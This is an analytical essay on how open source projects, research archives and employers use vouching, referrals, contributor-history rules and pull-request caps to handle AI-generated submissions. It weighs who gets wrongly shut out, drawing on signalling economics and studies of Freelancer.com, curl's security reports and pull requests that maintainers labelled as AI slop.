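# The unequal costs of vouching, referrals and known-contributor lists as answers to AI-generated floods

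## What these gates are and what it means to be shut out

Open source projects, research archives, employers and online forums all receive work or applications from people they have never met, and they need a rule, or gate, for deciding whose submission gets a reviewer's attention. Some gates are content checks, such as automated tests or a search for duplicates, which depend only on the submission. Others are sender-based and depend on whom the person submitting knows, what they have done before, or whether they are a real person. Generative AI has made plausible text, code and job applications very easy to produce, and many institutions have responded by adding sender-based gates. These gates save reviewers a lot of work, but they also turn away some strangers whose work was good enough to accept.

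In open source software the exchange takes place in public, so a gate is easy to observe. A person who wants to fix a bug copies the code, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change sent to the project for review. A maintainer, who has the right to accept changes, then merges it, asks for revisions or declines it. A capable programmer who uses the terminal program Ghostty might find a bug, fix it correctly and open a first pull request without knowing anyone on the project. Under Ghostty's contribution rules, a script closes that request before anyone reads the fix, because no maintainer has vouched for the programmer. The programmer can still ask for admission by posting a short description of the change and the reason for it, and may submit code once a maintainer approves.

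Steve Ruiz, who runs the drawing-software company tldraw, has both faced such a rule and set one. *Stay away from my trash!* (Ruiz, 2026) describes one of Ruiz's first big contributions, a pull request adding new arrowheads to another drawing tool, Excalidraw. The maintainers closed it the next day, pointing to their policy of discussing a problem before writing code for it. Ruiz read up on the history of the problem, went through several rounds of design with them, and wrote a second pull request, which they merged. In January 2026 Ruiz announced that tldraw would soon start closing all outsiders' pull requests automatically, though outsiders could still report problems and argue for designs.

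### Cheap to write, slow to review

As Ashley Wolf observes in GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026), a pull request now takes seconds to generate, but reviewing one takes no less work than before. The reviewer still has to understand what the change is for, judge whether it is correct and fits the rest of the system, integrate it, and accept responsibility for its upkeep (Robles and German, *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, 2026). In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain several data-processing projects at the Apache Software Foundation, describes contributors who open ten or more pull requests in a day and answer review comments within minutes with what looks like unedited AI output. Established contributors often wait weeks for his reply.

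In *Vouch*, the software behind Ghostty's rule, Mitchell Hashimoto (mitchellh on GitHub) recalls that for more than twenty years the work of understanding a codebase and implementing a change kept out many low-quality contributions. That work was a signal, meaning something observable that separates good contributors from bad ones because it is harder for the bad ones to produce. Once a tool does the work, maintainers can no longer infer as much about the sender from the finished code.

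A reviewer can run the code in the resulting submissions and see whether it passes its tests, but can't infer from it how much effort the sender put in, whether the sender understands it, or whether anyone will answer for it when it breaks. People often call these submissions "unverifiable", so the word needs some care. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correctness from "reviewability", the degree to which a submission gives a reviewer enough context, evidence and accountable human engagement to work with. A correct change can lack all of these, and an unfinished one can have them if the sender explains the aim and admits what is still uncertain.

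Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners with code-review experience to imagine a refactoring, a change that reorganizes code and is meant to leave its behavior unchanged, that had already passed the automated tests. For a human-written version, 52.3% said they would probably accept it without further explanation; for an AI-generated version, 19.7% did. Rahman and colleagues treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of authorship, since the AI question always came second and was worded slightly differently. Even so, many respondents did not consider passing the tests enough reason to accept the change.

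Ruiz had the same problem at tldraw. The AI-written pull requests looked good and passed every check, and the team had begun merging some. Then Ruiz noticed that the contributors ignored the project's template, abandoned large changes when a form still needed signing, and had dozens of other pull requests open across dozens of projects. Some pull requests fixed bugs that did not exist, because Ruiz's own AI script had written faulty bug reports and outsiders had fed them to their AI tools without asking whether they made sense.

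### Four gates that judge the sender

An insider is someone the institution already knows or trusts, and everyone else is an outsider. Sender-based gates differ in what gets an outsider treated more like an insider.

A **vouch** is an insider's statement that an outsider should be admitted. In Hashimoto's system, the project keeps a plain text file of usernames. A maintainer adds a name by posting a comment, and a script checks whether the author of each new pull request is in the file. The project can set the script to close pull requests from anyone not listed. On the research archive arXiv, an established author vouches for a first-time submitter by giving an endorsement. Both systems depend on a relationship, though it can be slight. At Ghostty, one well-written request may be enough, and the approval also covers later pull requests.

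In hiring, a **referral** is a vouch from an employee or other contact that gets a candidate's application attention a stranger's may not receive. The relationship usually predates the vacancy, so a candidate who knows nobody at the firm has no equivalent of Ghostty's request form. Such a candidate lacks social capital, the help and information people can get through those they know.

A **known-contributor list** admits people based on their past accepted work or account history. The Godot Foundation, which supports a widely used open source game engine, announced in *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) that anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs explicit permission before proposing a new feature or a major restructuring. Newcomers can still submit bug fixes and documentation, which lets them build the required record. Lamb uses history to rank the queue, giving priority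 to earlier contributors and to accounts more than a year old with reasonable work on other projects, alongside people who use the software. Lamb concedes that this leaves newcomers with a chicken-and-egg problem and trusts that motivated ones will find a way.

A **personhood credential** is a digital proof that its holder is a real, distinct person, and it doesn't reveal who they are. It defends against the Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many using false identities. For example, one of Lamb's projects now limits how many pull requests a contributor may have open at once, which does little against somebody with twenty accounts. The credential requires no friends or track record, but it does require whatever document, device or physical check the issuer demands. It also doesn't stop its holder from sending generated junk under a single name.

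None of the four examines the work itself. Institutions use these gates because a relationship or a good record may well predict good work, but relying on that prediction can let in bad work and shut out good work. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points to two well-known attacks on the software supply chain, the backdoor in the compression tool xz and the self-spreading Shai-Hulud worm. In both, the malicious releases came from developer accounts that others already trusted, so a list of trusted names would have let them through.

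### Who pays for a wrong refusal

False exclusion, the opposite failure, is turning away a person whose contribution would have been good enough. It is hard to count because a gate that works as designed closes the submission before anybody has judged it. Even when a person closes it, the record may give little or no reason. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop (low-value generated material) and found 1,786 in 76 projects. Maintainers left no reason on 439, most of those in two projects. On 117 they wrote only that the pull request looked AI-generated, and on 82 they cited the author's profile.

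Some of those authors may simply have been beginners. Raskin and colleagues accept that maintainers could have confused inexperience with AI use, but take some reassurance from only 4.1% of authors having protested. That figure is weak evidence, since a discouraged newcomer is likely to leave without arguing. Acceptance rates are ambiguous too. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that projects merged in 2025 was 18.18% below what the earlier pattern predicted. Either reviewers refusing more good work or outsiders sending more bad work could produce that shortfall.

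Someone who is wrongly excluded loses more than one merged change. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, the maintainer Neil (2026) writes that accepted contributions have career value because they appear on a public profile and recruiters often use them to find and screen candidates. The same reward explains part of the flood. The excluded person also loses feedback, though Lamb argues that this matters less than it did because AI tools now teach programming better than an overworked maintainer can. That may be right about technique, but an AI tutor cannot give anyone a record of accepted work. Refusal can also put people off for good. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Steinmacher and colleagues in which about 30% of people whose pull requests had not been accepted said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing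 again.

The institution's loss is more disputed. Ruiz suspects that an outsider's code is now worth less than nothing, because code has become easy to write and bad work is almost impossible to tell from good. Older figures give this some support. Pinto and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues also cite, found that casual contributors made up 48.98% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.73% of the recorded changes, so a project that shuts them out loses many people but little code. Robles and German think the people matter more. Maintainers have traditionally come from among contributors, and a user who needed an unusual feature could once improve its chances by building it, whereas a user who is shut out can only request it. Afroz and colleagues add that newcomers take time to become regulars, so a project can look healthy while its supply of future maintainers shrinks.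 Ruiz's own history fits this view rather well, because Excalidraw mostly gained the research and design behind that second pull request, from someone who cared enough to come back.

A gate also harms groups whose members it excludes more often than others. Two equally good programmers can have quite different chances of getting in if one went to university with a maintainer and the other lives in a country where nobody on the project has ever worked. Robles and German expect vouching to have this effect because of homophily, the tendency of people to know and recommend others like themselves. If insiders choose who may contribute, and later maintainers come from those they chose, the existing social circle can reproduce itself without anyone intending it. Robles and German base this argument on how social networks generally form and do not count whom Ghostty has admitted or refused.

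### What to compare a gate with

These gates should be compared with how projects worked before them, when not every stranger got a careful reading. Wolf points out that newcomers in the days of mailing lists had to subscribe, learn the culture and format a patch correctly, and that this effort filtered for engagement and "also excluded people". Pull requests lowered that barrier, but outcomes were still unequal. Research that Rahman and colleagues review links acceptance to social connections and contribution history as well as to the quality of the change, and one study, by Terrell and colleagues, found that acceptance patterns differed by the contributor's status and whether their gender was identifiable. Other contributors gave up because no one with authority over the project ever replied.

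Openness also burdened reviewers, many of them unpaid. The Godot Foundation admits that it was short of reviewers before AI and had "successfully ignored" the problem. Its reviewers put up with tedious work in their free time partly because they were training a possible future colleague, and the foundation calls it demoralizing when the advice goes to a machine. Afroz and colleagues analyzed mailing-list messages in which a mentor reported that several groups within the Python community were taking the year off because of burnout. When reviewers leave, fewer people remain to read outsiders' contributions.

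The comparison has to cover both how much exclusion there is and who bears it, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 strangers each send one submission, 10 of the submissions are good, and the reviewers have time to read 20. If they pick at random, they will find 2 good ones on average and leave 8 unread. Now suppose a vouching rule admits 15 of the strangers, 5 of them with good work. The reviewers read all 15 submissions and find 5 good ones, leaving 5 unread. By that count the gate is an improvement overall. But each good contributor had a one-in-five chance of being read under the random draw, while under the gate five are certain to be read and the other five have no chance, however often they try. If those five lack contacts for the same reason, the exclusion falls entirely on one group.

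The gain in the example depends on insiders vouching for good contributors more often than for others. If they vouched for friends regardless of skill, the 15 people they admitted would include one or two with good work, slightly fewer than in the random draw, and the other 85 would still have no chance of having their work read.

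## How AI weakened the signals that strangers relied on

Hashimoto remembers that effort used to keep poor code out of open source projects. That effort was a signal. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence set out the conditions under which a signal works, and they apply to job applications as much as to code.

### What makes a signal informative

Suppose an employer can't observe skill but can see whether an application is tailored to the job. Let W be what an applicant gains if the employer takes them for a skilled worker. Tailoring costs a skilled applicant S in time and trouble, and it costs an unskilled applicant U. Skilled applicants will tailor if S is less than W, and unskilled ones won't bother if U is more than W. The signal therefore separates the two groups when

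S < W < U.

Suppose W is $100. A skilled programmer understands the task quickly and spends $20 worth of time on the application, while an unskilled one would have to study the subject first, at a cost of $150. Only the skilled programmer tailors the application, so the employer can infer skill from a tailored application even if the tailoring itself is useless.

The signal works only if it costs the two groups different amounts. If tailoring cost everybody $50, everybody would do it, and if it cost everybody $150, nobody would. Benzell and Fradkin's podcast interview with the economist Bo Cowgill, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, illustrates this with a tribe that admits people who have killed a lion. The tribe doesn't need the lion, but it can use the kill as a test because killing a lion is much harder for the weak than for the strong. If the tribe gets guns, the weak can kill lions more easily,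 so a kill no longer shows much about a person's strength.

Now suppose a writing tool cuts the cost of tailoring to $1 for the skilled programmer and $2 for the unskilled one. The unskilled one still pays twice as much, but both tailor because both costs are far below $100. The employer can no longer judge skill by whether an application is tailored. If 30 of 100 applicants are skilled, the employer's best guess is that each has a 30% chance of being skilled. Skilled applicants can't stand out by not tailoring, because the employer may read that as a lack of interest. The economist Judd Kessler concludes in Knowledge at Wharton that applicants now need a tailored letter to be considered, but that it no longer sets them apart.

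### What happened to job applications

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The average job attracted about 29 applications before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and about 63 afterwards.

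Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model score proposals on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the post and understood how complex the task was, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as grammar and relevant experience. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got zero on the five job-specific questions. The site's click records also showed how long each worker spent between opening a post and applying. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half.

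Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. Workers who spent longer on their proposals wrote more tailored ones and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same increase in tailoring helped only as much as a price cut of about $15, and it no longer predicted how well the hired worker would do. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time.

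These comparisons show that the signal weakened, but not which workers lost jobs as a result. To study that, Galdin and Silbert built a structural model, a set of equations for how workers and employers make choices. Workers choose a price and an amount of effort, and effort is easier for more able workers, as in Spence's theory. Employers estimate ability from the price and an imperfect sign of that effort. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without written proposals, where employers could judge only by price and visible characteristics such as reputation.

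In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often, partly because more able workers tend to have higher costs and so do worse when applicants compete mainly on price. Wages fall by 5%, but employers end up about as well off as before because cheaper labor offsets the loss of skill.

The 19% loss of jobs among the top fifth of workers is a simulated result, not an observed one. The simulation removes the signal completely and keeps everything else as it was before ChatGPT, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight. Galdin and Silbert also had no direct test of ability, so they inferred it from workers' prices and effort. For these reasons, the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

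*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses a natural experiment on Freelancer.com. On April 19, 2023, the site launched, without warning, a button that generated a proposal from the job post. Only workers on certain paid plans had it, and employers could not see who used it. Cui and colleagues analyzed 5.5 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs from the months around the launch. They measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job post by how much the two overlapped in distinctive words.

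Access to the button made proposals more tailored, and the weakest writers gained most. Access may also have brought workers more callbacks, meaning private conversations with an employer, but that estimate is statistically weak and the effect faded after two months. The market-wide change was much clearer. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79%.

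Only about 17% of applications used the button after its launch, so these are large changes for a minority to cause. A simple model by Cui and colleagues explains how it could happen. If q is a worker's productivity and h is the observed quality of the letter, the employer's best estimate of q is

E[q | h] = μ + r × (h − μ − A × g(h)).

Here μ is average productivity, r is the weight that a letter deserves (between 0 and 1), A is the boost the tool gives, and g(h) is the chance that a letter of this quality had help. Because employers can't tell which letters had help, they mark down every letter, including those that people wrote alone, by A times g(h). GPT-4 may have caused some of the measured fall, since OpenAI released it five weeks before the button appeared and workers could use it too.

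Employers gave more weight to past reviews instead. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between callbacks and a worker's review score rose by only 5%, but Galdin and Silbert found a larger shift in a later period. Before ChatGPT, employers valued a reputation score one standard deviation higher about as much as a $28 lower price. In 2024, they valued it about as much as a $46 lower price. This works against newcomers, who have no reviews. After ChatGPT's release, about 84% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's sample had never won a job on the site, although they sent only about a fifth of the applications.

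Reputation had some value, since hired workers with higher scores were more likely to finish with five stars. But in Galdin and Silbert's model, everything an employer could see about a worker apart from the proposal and price explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. An employer who relies on reviews instead will pass over many able people who have none. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall hiring rate, so employers who did this may still have filled their jobs and not noticed a problem.

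*Labor market signals* (2026), a Tilburg University study of two field experiments, found that language models improved applicants' cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardized parts of the letter that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people. Some of the old signal may therefore survive in the less standard parts of a letter if recruiters can find out who wrote them, which employers on Freelancer.com could not do.

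Kessler advises employers to look for signals that AI can't copy, such as a recommendation from a former boss or an hour that the candidate spends having coffee with a current employee. The coffee does take time, but in Spence's terms, what matters is which candidates find the signal harder to send. A candidate who already knows someone at the firm can arrange the meeting with one message, while an equally skilled stranger may write to twenty people and get no answer. The signal then separates people partly by their connections, as referrals do.

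### When AI makes signals clearer

Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright argue in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can either blur or sharpen the difference between good and bad applicants, depending on who gains most from using it. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's effort and expertise, the boost from AI, and random noise. If AI boosts novices more than experts, pitches become more alike and evaluators make more mistakes. If it boosts experts much more than novices, pitches differ more and experts become easier to pick out. The covariance between expertise and boost, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together, determines which happens.

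Their experiment, run in 2023, had 343 people write pitches either for a job or for a new business. Each person had worked in only one of two fields, such as data science but not management consulting. They wrote a pitch in each field, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it. Evaluators with experience in the relevant field, 801 in all, made 6,440 judgments of how likely the writer was to have real expertise. When writers could use ChatGPT, the evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%, and their demand for costlier evidence, such as a background check, rose by about 6% to 9%.

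However, ChatGPT made the judgments of writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurate, because the experts among them gained more from it than the novices did. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an expert with limited English still knows the field's technical vocabulary and can use it to direct the tool. This matters for gates because many outsiders write in a second language. An institution that discards anything with signs of AI help may lose the clearest evidence it will get of what these people know.

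The average loss of 4% to 9% looks mild beside the collapse on Freelancer.com, but the pitches were a poor guide to expertise from the start and so had little information to lose. Across all the pitches, evaluators put the chance of expertise above 60% for 36% of those by experts and 32% of those by non-experts. The evaluators also knew which writers could use ChatGPT, and employers usually don't.

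In the podcast interview, Cowgill also suggests that a harder test might bring back the differences between applicants. If good applicants already score near the maximum, AI can only help the others catch up. A harder test leaves room for even an expert with AI to do better.

### When a reviewer stops reading

An employer with a vacancy will usually read at least some of the applications. A reviewer of unsolicited work can decide to read none of it, and whether that makes sense depends on the pool. Let p be the share of submissions that are good, v the value of a good one to the institution, and c the cost of reviewing one. Every review costs c, and it yields v with probability p, so the pool is worth reading when

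p × v > c, or equivalently p > c / v.

When a share p of submissions is good, a reviewer has to read 1/p submissions on average to find a good one. If a good submission is worth ten times the effort of a review (v = 10c), reviewing becomes worthwhile at a threshold of p = 10%.

The security reports sent to curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, show how quickly the share of valid submissions can fall. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, says the team used to confirm somewhat more than 15% of reports. In 2025, as AI-generated reports of nonexistent flaws poured in, the share fell below 5%. The team went from reviewing about 7 reports for each vulnerability it found to reviewing 20 or more.

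If a valid vulnerability report is worth the effort of ten reviews, the average review returns 1.5 times the effort it takes when 15% of reports are valid, but only half when 5% are. Nobody has measured this value for curl, and a serious flaw in such widely used software could be worth far more than ten reviews. The effort is better known. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, writes that assessing a report takes from hours to several days and usually involves several of the security team's seven members.

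When p is 5%, a reviewer applying the rule with a 10% threshold would refuse to read a stranger's report even if it described a real vulnerability and the reviewer had nothing against the sender. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating an individual according to the average of a group because information about that individual is missing or too hard to get.

Sender-based gates can shut out good work from strangers by dividing the pool. Suppose that 40% of submissions from known contributors are good, compared with 5% of those from strangers. A reviewer who reads only groups in which at least 10% of submissions are good will read everything from known contributors and nothing from strangers. Good submissions from strangers then go unread even if both averages are accurate. The refusals can also lower the strangers' average, because people who prepare careful work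 have reason to stop sending it if nobody reads it, while someone who generates reports automatically loses almost nothing by continuing.

Curl first tried to deal with bad reporters one at a time. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux and open source software, Stenberg added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Banning bad reporters failed because they could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming reduced the flood without ending it. At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying anyone for reports, including known researchers, but it still accepted reports from strangers. It couldn't make plausible reports hard to produce again, so it reduced W, what the sender stood to gain.

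### How curl's reports recovered

Within a few months the quality of the reports had improved greatly. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the confirmed share was back at 15% to 16%, that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and that almost all of them involved AI. By October, fabricated reports had been practically gone since spring, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). The team had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent.

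When asked online what curl had done to bring this about, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The end of the bounty a few weeks earlier may also have helped. But in an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, which suggests that better tools were the main cause. If curl had shut strangers out in January because of the 2025 average, the team would have had few reports from which to learn that the average had recovered.

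The same technology therefore had opposite effects in the two settings. A cover letter is useful mainly for what it shows about the writer, so a tool that writes everyone's letters destroys most of their value. A report of a real flaw is useful no matter who found it or how little they understood it, so better AI can raise p even as the reports show less about their senders. Code contributions fall in between, because maintainers often want an accountable person as well as a correct change.

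Better reports did not reduce the reviewers' workload. In September 2025 the team was getting three or four reports a week. In one stretch of October 2026, according to Stenberg's weekly note *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, it received about ten a day. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) note that better reports take longer to handle, and that people running the same tools send duplicates, which add work but no new information. So c went up and the average v went down, even with p restored. Time spent on one report also left less for others that might have been just as good.

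In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. From October 26, the project asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone could help assess and fix them. This spread the work without restricting who could report, but gave attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws.

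The value of p also depends on what the reviewers count as good. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free scanning service that curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed 5 of them and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it described. The share of good reports was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real defect does. The 11% is not quite comparable with the earlier 15%, because curl had meanwhile raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. No user had ever run into most of the defects, and Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

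## How open source projects filter contributors, and what happened to newcomers

Curl's security team kept reading reports from strangers even when fewer than one in twenty were valid. Other projects have become stricter about code contributions. Since February 2026, a script, a GitHub setting or a line in the contribution guidelines may stop a newcomer's first contribution before any maintainer sees it.

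### Asking for a vouch

Vouch, the software behind Ghostty's list of admitted usernames, is less than a year old. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open source software, its repository was created on February 5, 2026, and had 3,024 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, eleven days later. Hashimoto wrote in the announcement that insiders can also "denounce" a very bad user, which in effect blocks that person.

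Hashimoto lets each project decide who may vouch and on what grounds, saying, "I'm not the value police for the world." At first, a person's GitHub permissions determined whether they could vouch. A later release lets a project keep a separate list of people who may vouch, so a trusted helper can admit newcomers without also being able to change the code.

Two projects that run the same software can treat the same newcomer very differently. One might admit anybody who writes a sensible request, as Ghostty may do. Another might admit only people whom an existing contributor already knows, which would leave a newcomer without contacts almost no chance of getting in.

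The later release also lets all the projects in an organization share one list. Separate projects can combine their lists too, so a person trusted by one project doesn't have to ask again at the next (It's FOSS, *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*). This saves effort for people who already have a vouch but doesn't help those still seeking their first.

### GitHub's switches and caps

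In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators, who have write access to the code. Under that restriction, newcomers can read and comment on other people's pull requests but can't open their own. Projects usually give write access to people who have already contributed good work, so the restriction also stops newcomers from earning access by sending code. In late June, GitHub added a similar restriction for issues, the public threads where users report bugs and request features. If a project uses both restrictions, newcomers can do little except comment on existing threads.

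Capping pull requests is a milder filter. Since June 17, GitHub has let a project limit how many a person without write access may have open at once. Drafts don't count, and the project can exempt trusted contributors by putting them on a bypass list. In August, GitHub extended the setting to all of an organization's projects together (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

If a project limits each newcomer to two open submissions, someone with one bug fix won't notice, while someone with ten generated changes has to choose which two to send. The cap does more harm where reviews are slow. If maintainers take six weeks to answer, a newcomer with two good fixes in the queue has to wait that long or withdraw one before submitting a third, while a regular on the bypass list can submit it right away. Still, the cap lets every stranger submit something, which a vouching rule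 or a collaborators-only setting doesn't guarantee.

Some projects had set their own limits on open pull requests. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, a study of AI rules at 67 open source projects and communities, cite Jaeger, a tool for tracing requests through large software systems. Its maintainers limit how many pull requests a new contributor may have open and put the excess on hold or close it. Yang and colleagues point out that this shifts some of the waiting from reviewers to contributors, especially newcomers.

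GitHub's version, which limits how many pull requests each user can have open, takes much less work to adopt. In August, Linda Karlovská suggested to the steering committee of GRASS, a mapping and geographic analysis program, that a limit of two or three might improve quality (*GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Karlovská, 2026).

Moraes and Wolf (2026), in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, listed automatic exemptions among GitHub's next steps. These would let a project exempt people who had already had a pull request merged, whose accounts had reached a certain age, or who belonged to the organization. Maintainers would not have to keep a bypass list by hand, but the pull request limit would become a form of known-contributor list. Account age is the easiest condition for outsiders to meet, including patient spammers, because it takes only time.

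### Projects that take no outside code

Some projects don't accept code from strangers at all. Robles and German call them stewardship communities, in which a small core writes the code and everyone else can report problems, test the software or discuss its design. OpenAI accepts outside code for Codex, its coding agent, by invitation only. The developers of the web browser Ladybird no longer accept public pull requests, and the Symfony Language Tools developers have switched pull requests off.

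The maintainers of these projects use coding agents themselves. Once a maintainer understands a problem, directing an agent to fix it may take less work than reviewing a stranger's fix. In that case, even a flawless patch from a stranger makes more work for the maintainer.

This reason for closing has little to do with weakened signals. A vouch or a credential could help a maintainer recognize a capable newcomer, but it would not reopen a project whose maintainer would rather not receive newcomers' code at all. Better ways of judging strangers might reopen a project like tldraw. Yang and colleagues record that its team called the closure "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions".

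In a stewardship community, newcomers can make an impression only through good reports and discussion, and it isn't always clear what they gain by doing so. Robles and German could not tell from Codex's published rules whether an invitation makes someone a lasting contributor or covers only a single change.

### Different rules for newcomers and insiders

Projects that still accept outside code often regulate how contributors may use AI. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examined the policies of 209 projects and found that only 17 (8%) explicitly distinguish new contributors from regular ones. An AI model first classified the policies, and the two researchers then checked every case by hand. The sample combines very popular projects with projects from a list that volunteers collected, so the 8% doesn't describe open source as a whole.

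Some of these distinctions favor insiders. At five projects, including Ghostty and the data-analysis library Polars, maintainers may use AI as they see fit while outsiders must follow strict rules. The justification is that maintainers have already proved their judgment. At Transformers, a machine-learning library run by the company Hugging Face, Raskin and colleagues found a refusal whose stated reason was a rule against generative AI in a first contribution.

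Other rules protect newcomers. Six projects, including Firefox and the compiler project LLVM, reserve their "good first issues", small tasks that help beginners learn the code. LLVM's maintainers forbid using AI on these tasks because few are urgent and they are mainly for practice. Without such a rule, one person with a coding agent could finish every beginner task in an afternoon. In messages that Afroz and colleagues analyzed, mentors complained of contributors "monopolizing the simplest 'good first issues'". But the rule relies on honesty, because reviewers may not be able to tell a beginner's small fix from a generated one.

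Projects probably treat contributors differently more often than their written rules suggest. Robles and German name the Linux kernel and curl among four projects whose maintainers acknowledge expecting different things of different people, though this isn't in their official policies.

A rule that applies to everyone can also affect some newcomers more than others. NumPy, Matplotlib and several other projects accept AI-assisted code if the contributor discloses it, but they don't accept bug reports written by AI. Tests can catch some bad code, but somebody has to spend time trying to reproduce an invented bug to find out that it isn't real. The rule makes sense for reviewers, but it may be hard on people who struggle to write in English, unless the project makes an exception for translation. Robles and German argue that AI policies should not exclude people who need these tools to overcome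 a language barrier.

### Did newcomers' chances fall?

The broadest measurement of newcomers' results covers the period just before most of these gates appeared. Afroz and colleagues took 294 popular projects from a directory of projects with tasks for beginners, and collected about 1.2 million pull requests from January 2023 to December 2025. AI tools had spread everywhere, leaving no unaffected projects for comparison, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 and used it to forecast 2025 as though the earlier pattern had continued. The estimated effect is the gap between this forecast, called the counterfactual, and the real figures.

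The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, about 520 extra a week across the whole sample. The share that maintainers merged was 18.18% below forecast for one-time contributors and 3.45% below for recurring ones. The drop for one-time contributors was about 9 percentage points, which implies that maintainers merged about two in five of their pull requests instead of roughly half.

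One-time contributors had the largest fall in merge rate, but they sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week. Nearly all the rest came from recurring contributors, defined as anyone who sent the same project at least two pull requests or issues. That group can include both a maintainer of ten years and the stranger in Lamb's account who opens ten pull requests in a day, so the figures don't show that trusted regulars caused the flood.

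The fall in the merge rate can't show whether newcomers' work got worse or reviewers got stricter. If reviewers merge only good work, then

merge rate = p × a,

where p is the share of submissions that are good, as before, and a is the chance that a good submission gets merged. The data contain only the product of the two.

A drop in the merge rate for newcomers' pull requests doesn't show whether maintainers are wrongly rejecting more of them. Suppose 100 newcomers each send one pull request, 60 of these are good, and maintainers merge 50 of the good ones, wrongly rejecting 10. A year later, they merge 41 out of 100, which is 18% fewer. If only 49 were good this time, the maintainers may have been as careful as before, and they wrongly rejected 8. If 60 were still good, the maintainers had become more suspicious and wrongly rejected 19, almost twice as many as the year before.

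The merge rate of one-time contributors is also hard to interpret because of how the group is defined. Anyone who tries again after a refusal moves to the recurring group, so the only refused contributors left in the one-time group are those who gave up. If curt refusals made more people give up, the one-time merge rate would fall even if first attempts were as good as before and maintainers merged just as many.

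Experienced reviewers could help separate these explanations by rating a sample of refused pull requests without knowing who sent them. Researchers could also compare projects that adopted a gate with similar projects that didn't. Afroz and colleagues did neither, and their data end before Hashimoto released Vouch and GitHub added its new settings. They also left out projects that had disabled pull requests. Their result may help explain why maintainers wanted stricter gates, but it doesn't measure the effects of those gates.

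The forecasts have some support from a test in which Afroz and colleagues used January 2024 as a false date for the change. The model showed no false effect on pull requests, although it did show one on issues. But the estimates are hard to reconcile. For all contributors combined, the merge rate was only 1.06% below the forecast, a smaller fall than in either group, even though the balance between the groups hardly changed. This may be because the model forecast each series separately. The finding that one-time contributors saw the larger decline is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

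### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Raskin and colleagues studied 1,786 individual pull requests that maintainers had refused. They searched for titles and labels in which maintainers had used words such as "slop" or "AI spam", then removed false matches by hand. The monthly number of these pull requests rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July.

Maintainers merged only 11 of these pull requests. Another 97.9% were closed without merging, half of them within about six and a half hours. Maintainers closed 90% of the rejected pull requests, bots closed 5.9%, and the author closed the rest. The median pull request had one commit (a saved set of changes) and changed two files, the same as in a study of ordinary pull requests by Gousios and colleagues from before AI coding tools. Two-thirds were linked to an existing issue. A reviewer could not have picked them out by size or by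 whether they addressed a known problem.

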